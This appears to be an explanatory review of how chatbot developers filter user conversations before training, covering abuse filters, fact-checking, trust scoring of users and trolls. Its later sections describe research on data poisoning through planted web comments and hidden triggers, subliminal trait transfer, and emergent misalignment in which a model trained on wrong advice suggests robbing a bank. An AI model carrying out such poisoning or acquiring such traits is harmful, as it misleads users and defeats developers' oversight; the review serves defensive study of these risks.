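| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are language models trained to check requests to chatbots, so this task differed slightly from their normal one. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, and ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false flags. Sabadin and colleagues also have an interest in the result, since all three have positions at or advise a company that develops filters based on behaviour rather than wording. But native speakers did much better on the same Arabic and Hindi sentences, so the sentences weren't impossible to judge.

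A poor filter can increase the share of prejudiced content in training data. If 100 of 1,000 messages about a minority were hateful, a filter with the word list's English error rates would remove 474 of the 900 harmless messages but only 39 of the hateful ones. The share of hateful messages would rise from 10% to about 12.5%. With Qwen3Guard's error rates, it would fall to about 1%.

Using a larger model helps in some languages. Compared with a version less than a tenth its size, Qwen3Guard 8B cut false flags in English from 41% to 26% and misses from 15% to 9%. In Arabic it also made fewer false flags, but its misses rose from 50% to 63%. The trained classifier's typical score for harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language would spread its errors more evenly, but it would still distinguish hateful sentences from harmless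 ones little better than chance. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in languages the filters handle poorly to people who speak them, though they didn't test this.

Bluesky's more detailed policy is the other remedy with a measured benefit. If a policy includes exceptions, a filter can allow people to quote an insult to condemn it. However, Majumdar and colleagues measured only the overall improvement, not how much minorities or dialect speakers benefited.

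### Replacing bad replies instead of dropping them

Even a good filter leaves some abuse in the data, and a little can be enough to make a chatbot behave badly. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained three chatbots on harmless small talk mixed with toxic conversations. One mixture had 40,000 samples, 30% of them offensive. The other had 22,000 samples, and 10% of them had subtler faults, such as agreeing with a toxic remark, giving a biased opinion or ignoring a user's distress.

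The filters missed many of these samples. OpenAI's filter caught 55% of the offensive samples and 64% of the subtler ones, and Perspective caught 52% and 56%. OpenAI's filter caught 84% of the biased opinions but only 37% of the replies that ignored distress. Cheruvu and colleagues built a better filter by asking Llama 2, a model with safety training, whether it was safe to continue each conversation. It caught 86% of the offensive samples and 83% of the subtler ones.

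They then sent each chatbot toxic messages and measured how often its replies were toxic. For the chatbot based on Llama 2, the rate was 51% after training on the unfiltered offensive mixture and 60% after the subtler one. Without any toxic samples in training, the rates were 9% and 13%. The table shows the results of treating the flagged samples in different ways.

| Treatment of flagged samples | Offensive, OpenAI's filter | Offensive, Llama 2 filter | Subtler, OpenAI's filter | Subtler, Llama 2 filter |
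|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 38% | 28% | 53% | 44% |
| Reply replaced with a stock reply | 7% | 1% | 14% | 7% |
| Stock reply plus preference training | 3% | 0.2% | 7% | 3% |

The Llama 2 filter would have missed only about 370 of the 2,200 subtler samples, less than 2% of the remaining data. The chatbot still gave toxic replies 44% of the time, probably because the missed samples were almost the only ones that showed how to answer a toxic message. Removing bad samples doesn't teach the chatbot what to say instead.

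The preference training used pairs of replies to the same message, the toxic original and its replacement. It increased

log σ( β [ log(P_good ÷ P_good before) − log(P_toxic ÷ P_toxic before) ] )

where each P is the probability of a reply, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.3. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the toxic one, σ gives about 0.60. The method doesn't just copy the good reply; it also pushes the toxic one down, and so makes use of the samples that the filter flagged.

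Cheruvu and colleagues also tried replacements that a language model wrote to suit each conversation. These usually made the chatbot's replies more coherent but protected it less. With OpenAI's filter and the offensive mixture, 15% of replies were still toxic even after preference training.

The complete method, called Optimus, also works less well when a filter misses most cases of the most common fault. Cheruvu and colleagues reduced the filter's recall to 15% for one kind of subtle fault at a time. The chatbot's rate of toxic replies stayed close to normal when the filter missed biased opinions or replies that ignored distress. When it missed replies that agreed with toxic remarks, 46% of the chatbot's answers were toxic. The true rates in all these tests may be higher, because the classifier that judged the replies missed about 40% of toxic ones.

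In another test, which was closer to live learning, the researchers repeatedly retrained a small, older chatbot on recent conversations, some of which were with attackers posing as ordinary users. Without a defence, 55% of its replies to toxic messages were toxic. An earlier filtering method reduced this to 18%, and Optimus to 0.6%.

However, replacing replies makes false flags more harmful. If a filter wrongly flags a message in which a user mentions being gay, and the developer replaces the chatbot's friendly reply with a stock apology, the chatbot learns to avoid the subject. The Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged only 2 to 3% of harmless samples, but those were small talk between paid workers, not a test of dialects or minority groups. A developer would need to run a group-swap test on the filter before using it to replace replies.

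### Whether a model needs some toxic text

Removing every toxic example can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) trained several versions of a billion-weight model from scratch. Each version received the same amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan that made up between 0 and 25% of the total. The versions trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. The paper cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, which also found that filtering weakened toxicity detection and reduced performance on most question-answering tasks.

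The models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text without correction, but they were easier to correct. The researchers located activity inside each model that distinguished toxic from harmless text, then shifted it towards harmless while the model was generating text. With this correction, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data produced less toxic text than the model trained on none. The benefit shrank once the share of 4chan data passed a certain point.

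The experiment doesn't justify letting a chatbot learn from abusive conversations that haven't been labeled. The models were small, the researchers added the toxic text before any safety training, and it helped only when they applied a correction afterwards. A chatbot that learns from its users usually starts from a model already trained on plenty of toxic text. The experiment gives more support to keeping some bad samples with a clear label, or as the rejected half of a pair, than to training on them as if they were good replies.

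### Updating filters from live traffic

Insults change, so developers have to keep filters up to date. They can retrain a classifier on newly labelled messages, as Meta did with BlenderBot's safety classifier, or edit the rules that a language model applies. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a third approach, in which the filter compares each message with a library of past decisions and classifies it by a vote among the most similar cases. Changing the labels in the library changes later decisions without retraining. A wrong label can affect every similar message, but an editor can find and correct it.

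Lattice, one of the filters in the precision table above, updates its own rules. It checks each new conversation against those rules and against a general safety check. If only the general check flags a conversation, the rules may have a gap. A language model then writes variations designed to get past the rules, and another step broadens or narrows the rules in response. Lattice keeps the new rules only if F1 doesn't fall. In a trial on 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight possible gaps and changed its rules five times, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. Lattice's published procedure scores the new rules on the same conversations it searched for gaps, so part of the gain might not carry over to other conversations.

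The procedure can't find a gap that both checks miss, which is quite likely to happen because the same language model runs both. It also looks for real conversations that the rules missed but not for ones they wrongly flagged, so it may flag more and more over time. And the rule about F1 needs correct labels. The trial had them because the conversations came from an annotated dataset, but live traffic has no labels.

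Retraining a filter only on the messages it flagged creates a similar blind spot. In the example of 100,000 messages, annotators who checked all 6,700 flagged messages could correct 4,900 false flags, but they would see none of the 200 abusive messages that got through. The retrained filter would probably become more precise without learning about the abuse it had missed.

Trolls can distort an update even if they aren't trying to. If they attack a minority for several weeks, the group's name will appear mostly in abusive messages, as it did in HateXplain. A classifier retrained on those messages may start to flag the name itself and exclude group members' own conversations from training. The filter's average score could still improve, because it would catch more of the attacks.

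To guard against this, a developer can test every update on a fixed set of labelled messages that never comes from live traffic. The set should include swapped sentences, harmless messages in different dialects, and prejudice without slurs, and the developer should compare how often the filter flags harmless messages and misses harmful ones for each group. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the normal error rate is 10%, about 200 examples per group give an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rate is ten percentage points higher, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800. Each group needs that many harmless examples and that many harmful ones, so detecting five-point differences across ten groups takes about 16,000 labelled messages.

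## How do filters detect false or misleading content?

A filter can recognise a falsehood only by comparing the message with documents or with what a model already knows. Documents may be missing, and a model's knowledge goes out of date. Outdated knowledge is a serious problem for live learning, because news and corrections are among the most useful things users can teach a chatbot.

### Checking one user's claim

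Suppose that in January 2026 a user told a chatbot, "US forces captured Nicolás Maduro last night, and about time too." Maduro was then the president of Venezuela, and the user was right. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the steps used in CheckThat!, a series of research competitions on automatic fact-checking. Applied to this message, they are:

1. Pick out the claims worth checking. The capture is one, while "about time too" is an opinion. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also has the model split a complicated claim into smaller ones at this stage.
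2. Look for an existing fact-check of the same claim. For news a few hours old there probably isn't one.
3. Retrieve evidence. The filter has to turn "last night" into a date, or it may find older articles in which Maduro is still in office.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence and return a verdict of supported, refuted or undecided.
5. Write a short explanation, which a human auditor can check.

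AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers have judged, has two labels for undecided claims, "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence", according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). A developer might keep supported claims for training, correct or drop refuted ones, and hold the rest until more evidence arrives.

Statements that are true but misleading, like "Sydney is a capital city" in the earlier example, can pass all five steps. To catch them, the filter has to take the question as input too and check what a reader would conclude from the answer.

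### How often the verdicts are right

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on four sets of claims. The best system judged 70% of scientific claims correctly, but none exceeded 45% on a set of climate claims checked against Wikipedia. The main weakness was in finding evidence. When the researchers gave the systems the correct evidence in place of what they had found, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

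Language models can be less accurate with bad evidence than with none. On climate claims from social media, their accuracy fell when they were given the retrieved documents. The best result on these claims, 62%, came from a model given only the claims, probably because their wording revealed some of the answers. The two most elaborate systems came from a competition that allowed one modest graphics card and a minute per claim, so a large company could do better.

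News is closer to what users tell chatbots. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 4,392 claims about events from November 2025. The best overall score was 72.4%. A language model wrote the claims and people checked them, so real users' claims may be vaguer and harder to judge.

Accuracy figures also depend on the mix of claims. A program that labeled every claim "refuted" would score 66% on the AVeriTeC sample used by *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), but it would be useless for live learning because it would reject every true statement.

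### Why true news can look false

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes a test in which WIRED asked several chatbots about Maduro's capture hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." WIRED called such errors "expected behavior", because a model's training data ends at some date. A filter that relied on the same model's memory would have rejected a user's true message about the capture.

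The central difficulty in filtering for truth is rejecting users' errors without also rejecting their valid corrections. Suppose 1,000 users contradict a chatbot, and 300 of them are right. A filter that checks their claims only against the chatbot's existing knowledge rejects all 1,000, including the 300 valid corrections. A filter that uses outside evidence and classifies 80% of each group correctly would keep 240 valid corrections and 140 errors. About 63% of what it kept would be right, compared with 30% before filtering, but the data would still need another check before being used for training.

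In imitation training, if a model gives a statement a probability of 0.99, its loss on that statement is 0.01. If it gives the statement a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and training will usually change the weights much more. A filter that keeps only statements to which the model already gives a high probability therefore keeps the samples that would teach it least.

A filter that uses a search engine can still be influenced by the model's beliefs. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) had Llama 3.1 write imaginary documents for and against a claim, which influenced the evidence the system retrieved. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting document for a claim it believed was false, which biased the search against that claim. The final verdicts changed little in this experiment, but a model with outdated knowledge may search less thoroughly for evidence that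 it is wrong. A model that judges whether a user's correction improved an answer can make similar errors.

Filters can check more news claims if they wait for evidence. Xu and colleagues gave the models evidence from three dates and had people decide which claims could be settled with it. They could settle 16% of the claims with evidence from three days before an event, 64% with evidence from the day itself, and 66% with evidence from three days later. About a third of the claims were ambiguous by design, so almost every claim that could be settled within three days could be settled on the day of the event. Batch updating leaves time to wait for this evidence, but online updating may not.

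However, the events came from Google News, and plenty of what users know never gets that much coverage. A shop's new opening hours, for example, may appear on one web page or none. Some new claims can be checked without new evidence. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found recently published claims that a model could settle by combining older facts.

### When many users report the same thing

If hundreds of users say that a shop has changed its hours, they are probably right, even if the filter can't find a document to confirm it. Each report changes the odds that the claim is true:

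odds after = odds before × [ P(report if true) ÷ P(report if false) ]

Suppose the filter starts by giving the claim a 1% chance of being true, and each report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 9%, two to 50% and three to 91%.

This works only if the reports are independent. If three users copied the same false post, the second and third reports would have arrived whether or not the claim was true, so their ratio is close to 1 and the chance stays at 9%. Repeated reports of a popular misconception have the same weakness. Thousands of people would say that antibiotics cure colds even though they don't, so another person saying it adds almost no evidence.

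The common source can also be the chatbot, if users repeat a rumour that it told them. A developer can check whether the chatbot made the claim first, and look for signs of copying such as near-identical wording, links to the same page, or a burst of messages after a post goes viral. These checks will miss some copies, because people put things in their own words. Repetition is most convincing when users could see the fact for themselves, as with a closed road or a software menu that has moved.

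### Contested and political claims

Some disputes concern facts, others values, and many mix the two. "The new tax raised prices by 2%" can be checked in principle, although economists may disagree about how much of the rise the tax caused. "The new tax is unfair" can't be checked in the same way. A filter can separate factual claims from value judgments, but people may then argue about which statistics to use or which institution to trust.

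Professional fact-checkers set the standard in AVeriTeC, but in a chatbot's training filter the company sets it by choosing the sources, writing the instructions and deciding how much evidence is enough. A government agency may be the best source on a country's population but a poor one on its own misconduct. If the company published its list of sources and let people challenge it, the choice would be easier to examine, though that wouldn't make the choice neutral.

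Abstaining also has a drawback, because a filter that drops every claim it can't decide on will lose true ones. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked a random sample of claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. Wikipedia and a selection of web sources supported 68.4% of the claims but could neither support nor refute 30.5%. If 1,000 claims from users split the same way, and a fifth of the undecided ones were false, dropping all 305 undecided claims would keep out 61 false claims and lose 244 true ones. Most of the lost claims would probably be obscure rather than political, so a filter should record why it couldn't decide.

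The argument for leaving contested political material out of training is that a mistake in the shared weights affects every user, and an organised group could skew the training by supplying many chats. Leaving it out also stops training from rewarding the chatbot for taking each user's side.

When a developer excludes political chats, the model keeps whatever slant it had from earlier training, and nobody's complaint can correct it. A group could also get a well-established fact excluded by disputing it loudly enough. If the filter treats a minority's accounts of discrimination as political, the model will learn less about that minority's experience.

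A narrower rule seems better than excluding whole subjects. The developer could train on factual claims with good evidence, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and ignore thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the political position an answer takes. The chatbot could then explain what each party says about a tax without learning which party the user prefers. Human reviewers would still have to decide the difficult cases, and their politics could affect the result.

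### When wrong answers change more than the facts

Training a chatbot on false answers in one field can also make it behave badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models sometimes gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are much harder for a filter to spot.

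The effect appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, though in programming it took 75%. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also produced the effect, and this is closer to what happens when users click thumbs-up on falsehoods. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar result for an open model, OLMo 3 7B, which gave misaligned answers (broadly, harmful or unethical ones) more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about careers, cars or education.

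Ordinary user data should be less dangerous, because most of it isn't wrong advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an even mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat, and only one showed a significant broad effect. The damage can also be easy to repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues nearly eliminated it in one model with 120 samples of correct code. However, mixing in good data may only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on such a mix passed general tests but still misbehaved on questions that resembled the bad training data.

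Their own experiments suggest that it matters whether the model believes what it learns. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to math problems. When the answers were slightly wrong, 4% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% when the answers were the most absurd.

They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent events, one at a time. A probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, estimated whether the model still represented the true version as true. The more the model did so while stating the false version, the worse it behaved elsewhere. For 11 of the 12 events, the model behaved better when its training answers came from a coherent story in which the false event had happened than when they simply asserted it.

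This could also be a problem for true corrections, because a model that has firmly learned an old fact may process a new one just as it would a falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test true news from after the model's training, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on such news has the same side effects. If it does, developers should teach a correction along with its background and consequences instead of repeating a bare statement. That would fit the finding by O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues that facts last better in a model's weights when the training examples are varied.

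Abuse filters rarely detect false claims about events. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-event dataset, and GPT-4o, prompted to look for harm, flagged at most 1.2%, though both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Screening by predicted effect

A developer can screen a sample by predicting how training on it would change the model, rather than by examining what it contains. Anthropic researchers proposed persona vectors for this in 2025. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy.

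Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, explain how to find one. The researcher instructs the model to answer some questions in a sycophantic way and others in a non-sycophantic way, then calculates

v = average activations for sycophantic answers − average activations for the others

To score a training sample, the developer compares the answer in the data with the answer the model would have written itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

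score = v · [ activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer ]

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v is (1, 2), and the activations are (3, 4) for the training answer and (2, 1) for the model's own answer, then the difference is (1, 3) and the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. A high score means that the training answer is more sycophantic than the model's own answer, so training on it will probably make the model more sycophantic. The model's own answer is subtracted because a flattering training answer changes little if the model would have flattered the user anyway.

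Kowal and colleagues also tried a faster version that leaves out the model's own answer. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the full formula and nearly 20 minutes for an older method that traces how each example affects the weights. They used all of these methods on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which are toxic.

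Training a small model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for "evil" behaviour from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training it on only the 5% of the data that the fast method ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. This is encouraging because the conversations are real, though the harm was small to begin with and the test didn't measure false beliefs.

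The methods that use only a vector had more trouble when the bad data looked nothing like the trait. On math problems containing mistakes, the fast version sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made a model more "evil". Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that persona vectors detected the falsehood in their datasets but gave similar scores to the more damaging and less damaging versions.

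Developers must also name in advance the traits they are worried about, and vectors for some traits are hard to extract. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two models. The usual method failed to produce a vector for "evil" in one model because it refused to write the evil examples. A vector from a specially trained copy of that model worked.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Sometimes a content filter has nothing to find in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything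 that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

The student often picked up the teacher's preference. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary number lists. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal.

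In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes before training. They averaged a model's activations over the whole dataset, then added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions. A keyword filter and GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
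|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted three of the increases, though it badly underestimated the one for Reagan, and for New York it predicted a rise when the preference fell sharply. Wang, Xu and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, which a developer couldn't do without knowing the answer. Every sample in each dataset came from a biased source, whereas a chatbot company would have a mixture of normal and biased data, which the researchers left for later work.

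In the standard experiments, the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) attributes the transfer of traits to this shared starting point, which gives both models the same internal coordinate system. But a shared base model may not always be necessary, since *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a route through the model's vocabulary that doesn't depend on it.

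Users' own words are unlikely to pass on a bias this way, because users aren't copies of the chatbot. But conversations also include the chatbot's replies. If a company trains a new version on replies from an earlier version of the same model, the two versions share a starting point, as the models in these experiments did. A bias in the old version could then pass to the new one through replies about recipes or spreadsheets. None of these experiments tested this with real chats, but the possibility is a reason to test the finished model for bias even when its training data looks clean.

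### Planted propaganda

Filters for web data show what happens when nobody checks for truth. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a model's training text. They simulated the comments so as not to disturb real websites. The chance is the product of three steps:

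0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, the number that was enough to create a hidden trigger in the study by Souly, Rando and colleagues. A program that posts comments automatically could do that, but fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, so it would be harder than the estimate suggests.

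The filters removed pages that looked badly written or weren't in English, but they could not detect false claims. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter. Some companies also have a language model rewrite web text to improve it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting almost always removed gibberish, but it kept 65% of the planted claims that one brand was better than another and made them read better.

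They then trained small models on text containing such claims. When one token in a thousand came from planted text, their largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean conversations, it favoured the brand only 2.6 percentage points more often than a clean model given the same training. The effect faded less in smaller models.

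These results don't carry over directly to chats. A chatbot company receives conversations directly from users, and it can see which account sent them, how users rated the answers and whether hundreds of accounts are pushing the same claim. But an attacker doesn't need to find a web page that accepts comments. Developers also tend to train on chats late in the process, so there may be less training on clean data afterwards to weaken a planted claim.

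## Can a system work out which users to trust?

A chatbot company knows which account sent each message, so it can judge a message partly by what else the account has sent. A user who labels one insult harmless may have misread it, but one who does this ten times is probably a troll. In experiments, judging users by their records undid much of the damage that trolls did. This method works poorly for people with short records, and it can mistake honest users in the minority for trolls.

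### Helpers and six kinds of troll

This line of work began with an experiment at Meta, described in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). In its test, called SafetyMix, users submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from those labels. A troll who labels an insult "safe" misleads the classifier much as a thumbs-up on an insult would mislead a chatbot.

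The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that paid workers had written. Half were deliberately hard to classify, such as abuse without swear words. The researchers knew the correct label for every message, so they could simulate users by giving each one about ten messages and changing some of the labels. Helpers always labelled correctly. There were six kinds of troll:

- Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
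- Master trolls did the same, but with the hard messages.
- Lazy trolls picked a label at random 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls called everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls called everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls sent only subtle abuse and called it safe.

Each experiment mixed equal numbers of helpers and one kind of troll. The classifier had 128 million weights and learned from only 200 messages, with another 24 used to decide when to stop training. Ju and colleagues kept these numbers small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, and the 100 unsafe ones together counted as much towards the score as the 900 safe ones.

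Ordinary trolls did the most damage. When half the users were trolls who gave wrong labels 80% of the time, about 40% of all labels were wrong, and the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%.

### Removing messages, users or both

Most of the defences follow the same procedure:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the others, and have it predict the labels in the part set aside. Repeat this for every part.
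3. Compare each prediction with the label the user gave.
4. Remove suspicious data and train the final classifier on what remains.

Setting a part aside matters because a classifier that had already learned from a troll's label might just repeat it.

In step 4, the program can remove every message whose label differs from the prediction, or every message from a user whose labels differ too often. A combined method removes every message from the worst users, then only the mismatched messages from everyone else.

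A softer method gives each message a score. If p is the predicted probability that a message is unsafe, the trust in its label is p if the user said "unsafe" and 1 − p if the user said "safe". Then

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

and the program removes messages that score below some threshold. Suppose two users send the same backhanded compliment and both label it safe. The classifier gives it a 60% chance of being unsafe, so the trust in either label is 0.4. The first user's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, and the second user's have 0.3. With α at 0.5, the first user's message scores 0.65 and the second's 0.35, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps one and removes the other. With α at 1, the users' records don't count, and both messages score 0.4.

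Someone who behaves well for a while could also get a few bad labels accepted. With these settings, the first user could submit a label with a trust of only 0.1 and still reach the threshold.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate after each treatment. The oracle knew exactly which labels were wrong and removed only those.

| Treatment | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
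|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Single messages | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Whole users | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Combined method | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Oracle | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method reduced the error to 12%, not far from the oracle's 8%, even though it discarded a lot of good data. Its recall was 83% and its precision 54%, so if 80 of the 200 labels were wrong, it removed about 66 of them along with about 57 correct ones. This reduced the share of wrong labels from 40% to roughly 18%. When there were no trolls, the combined method raised the error from 4% to 5%, while the soft score left it at 4%.

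No method beat plain training against gaslight trolls. One that blended the classifier's own predictions into the labels matched it at 21% error, and the rest did worse. Ju and colleagues suspect that the classifier struggled because it never saw subtle abuse with the correct label. That can't be the whole explanation, since the oracle had no such examples either and still reached 5% error. Removing users entirely caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages with almost no false alarms, yet it gave the highest error.

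This failure matters for chatbots because most users never label their own messages. A developer who trains on everything users write in effect labels all of it as acceptable, including subtle abuse.

Ju and colleagues also tested their methods on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, which had no user labels to check. They scored each message with an existing safety classifier, then averaged in the scores of the user's other messages. Paid workers had judged 31% of users' messages in this data to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three workers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. Including the user's other messages identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message alone, for several values of α. Meta later used user-based cleaning when it trained BlenderBot 3x.

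The real-world check is encouraging but narrow. It measured detection, not whether a chatbot trained on the cleaned data improved. The scores also came from a classifier for unsafe language, so a polite user who repeated the same falsehood in every message would have scored well.

### Trolls who are reliably wrong

The SafetyMix methods rely on most labels being right. If trolls outnumber helpers and agree with each other, the classifier will learn from the trolls and treat helpers as suspicious. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, looked for a solution in research on essay grading, where several graders read each essay and some are stricter than others.

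In Ilagan's method, several users label each message. A program then uses latent class analysis to sort the messages into two groups based only on the pattern of labels. It starts with a rough guess at the groups and estimates how often each user labels messages in each group "safe". It then uses those estimates to improve the grouping, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Because the program doesn't process the text, it needs far less computing than training a language model.

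Suppose a helper is right 95% of the time. When the helper says "safe", the odds that the message is safe rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. A troll who is wrong 95% of the time is just as informative, because a "safe" from the troll lowers the odds by the same factor. Someone who clicks at random says "safe" equally often for safe and unsafe messages, so their answer doesn't change the odds.

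Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages. Five users labelled each message, and helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. When 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method still recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. It failed when 90% of users gave random labels 95% of the time, and was sometimes worse than a simple majority vote.

The labels alone can't show which of the two groups is safe, so the method has to rely on an assumption. Ilagan assumes the larger group is safe, reasoning that any decent chatbot produces safe replies more than half the time. If a small batch contained mostly unsafe messages, the method would reverse every label.

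Having five people label each message also takes five times as many ratings, and users would read parts of each other's conversations. Ilagan lacked the computing power for a direct comparison with the SafetyMix methods. The simulated trolls were unusually consistent. A real troll may lie only about one politician or one minority and label everything else honestly, so reversing all of that person's labels would do harm.

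### Estimating trust during preference training

Later work applies the same ideas to choices between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model of preferences assumes all annotators judge the same way. It also reports that several studies have added a number for each annotator's reliability.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let that number go below zero. For a rater with trust t,

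P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( t × [reward of A − reward of B] )

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, a rater with t = 1 prefers A 88% of the time, one with t = 0 prefers it 50% of the time, and one with t = −1 only 12%. The program learns the rewards and everyone's trust together, and effectively reverses the choices of raters with negative trust. Unlike Ilagan's method, it doesn't need several people to rate the same thing.

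The method needs reliable raters to outnumber hostile ones. Reversing every reward and every trust value fits the data equally well, so the program could assign positive trust to the hostile raters. When reliable raters were in the majority, it chose correctly between the two solutions in about 99% of simulated settings. Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on robot-control tasks, where it is usually clear which movement is better. With a chatbot, reversing the choices of users with negative trust could backfire. If most users reward flattery, the few who consistently mark it down could get negative trust, and the program would count their objections as votes for flattery.

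Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model's own opinion to judge each vote. Let p be the probability, according to the model, that the chosen answer really is better, and r the rater's reliability so far. The confidence that the vote is correct is

w = p × r ÷ [ p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r) ]

Suppose two people choose an answer that the model gives only a 20% chance of being better. If the first person's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, and training still favours the chosen answer. If the second person's reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27, and training favours the other answer. The system then updates each person's reliability to the average confidence in all their votes.

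Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a collection of choices by 227 annotators. The method raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.3% to 44.4%. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to the wrong votes. An outdated model might do the same on recent news, and lower its reliability estimates for users who correct it.

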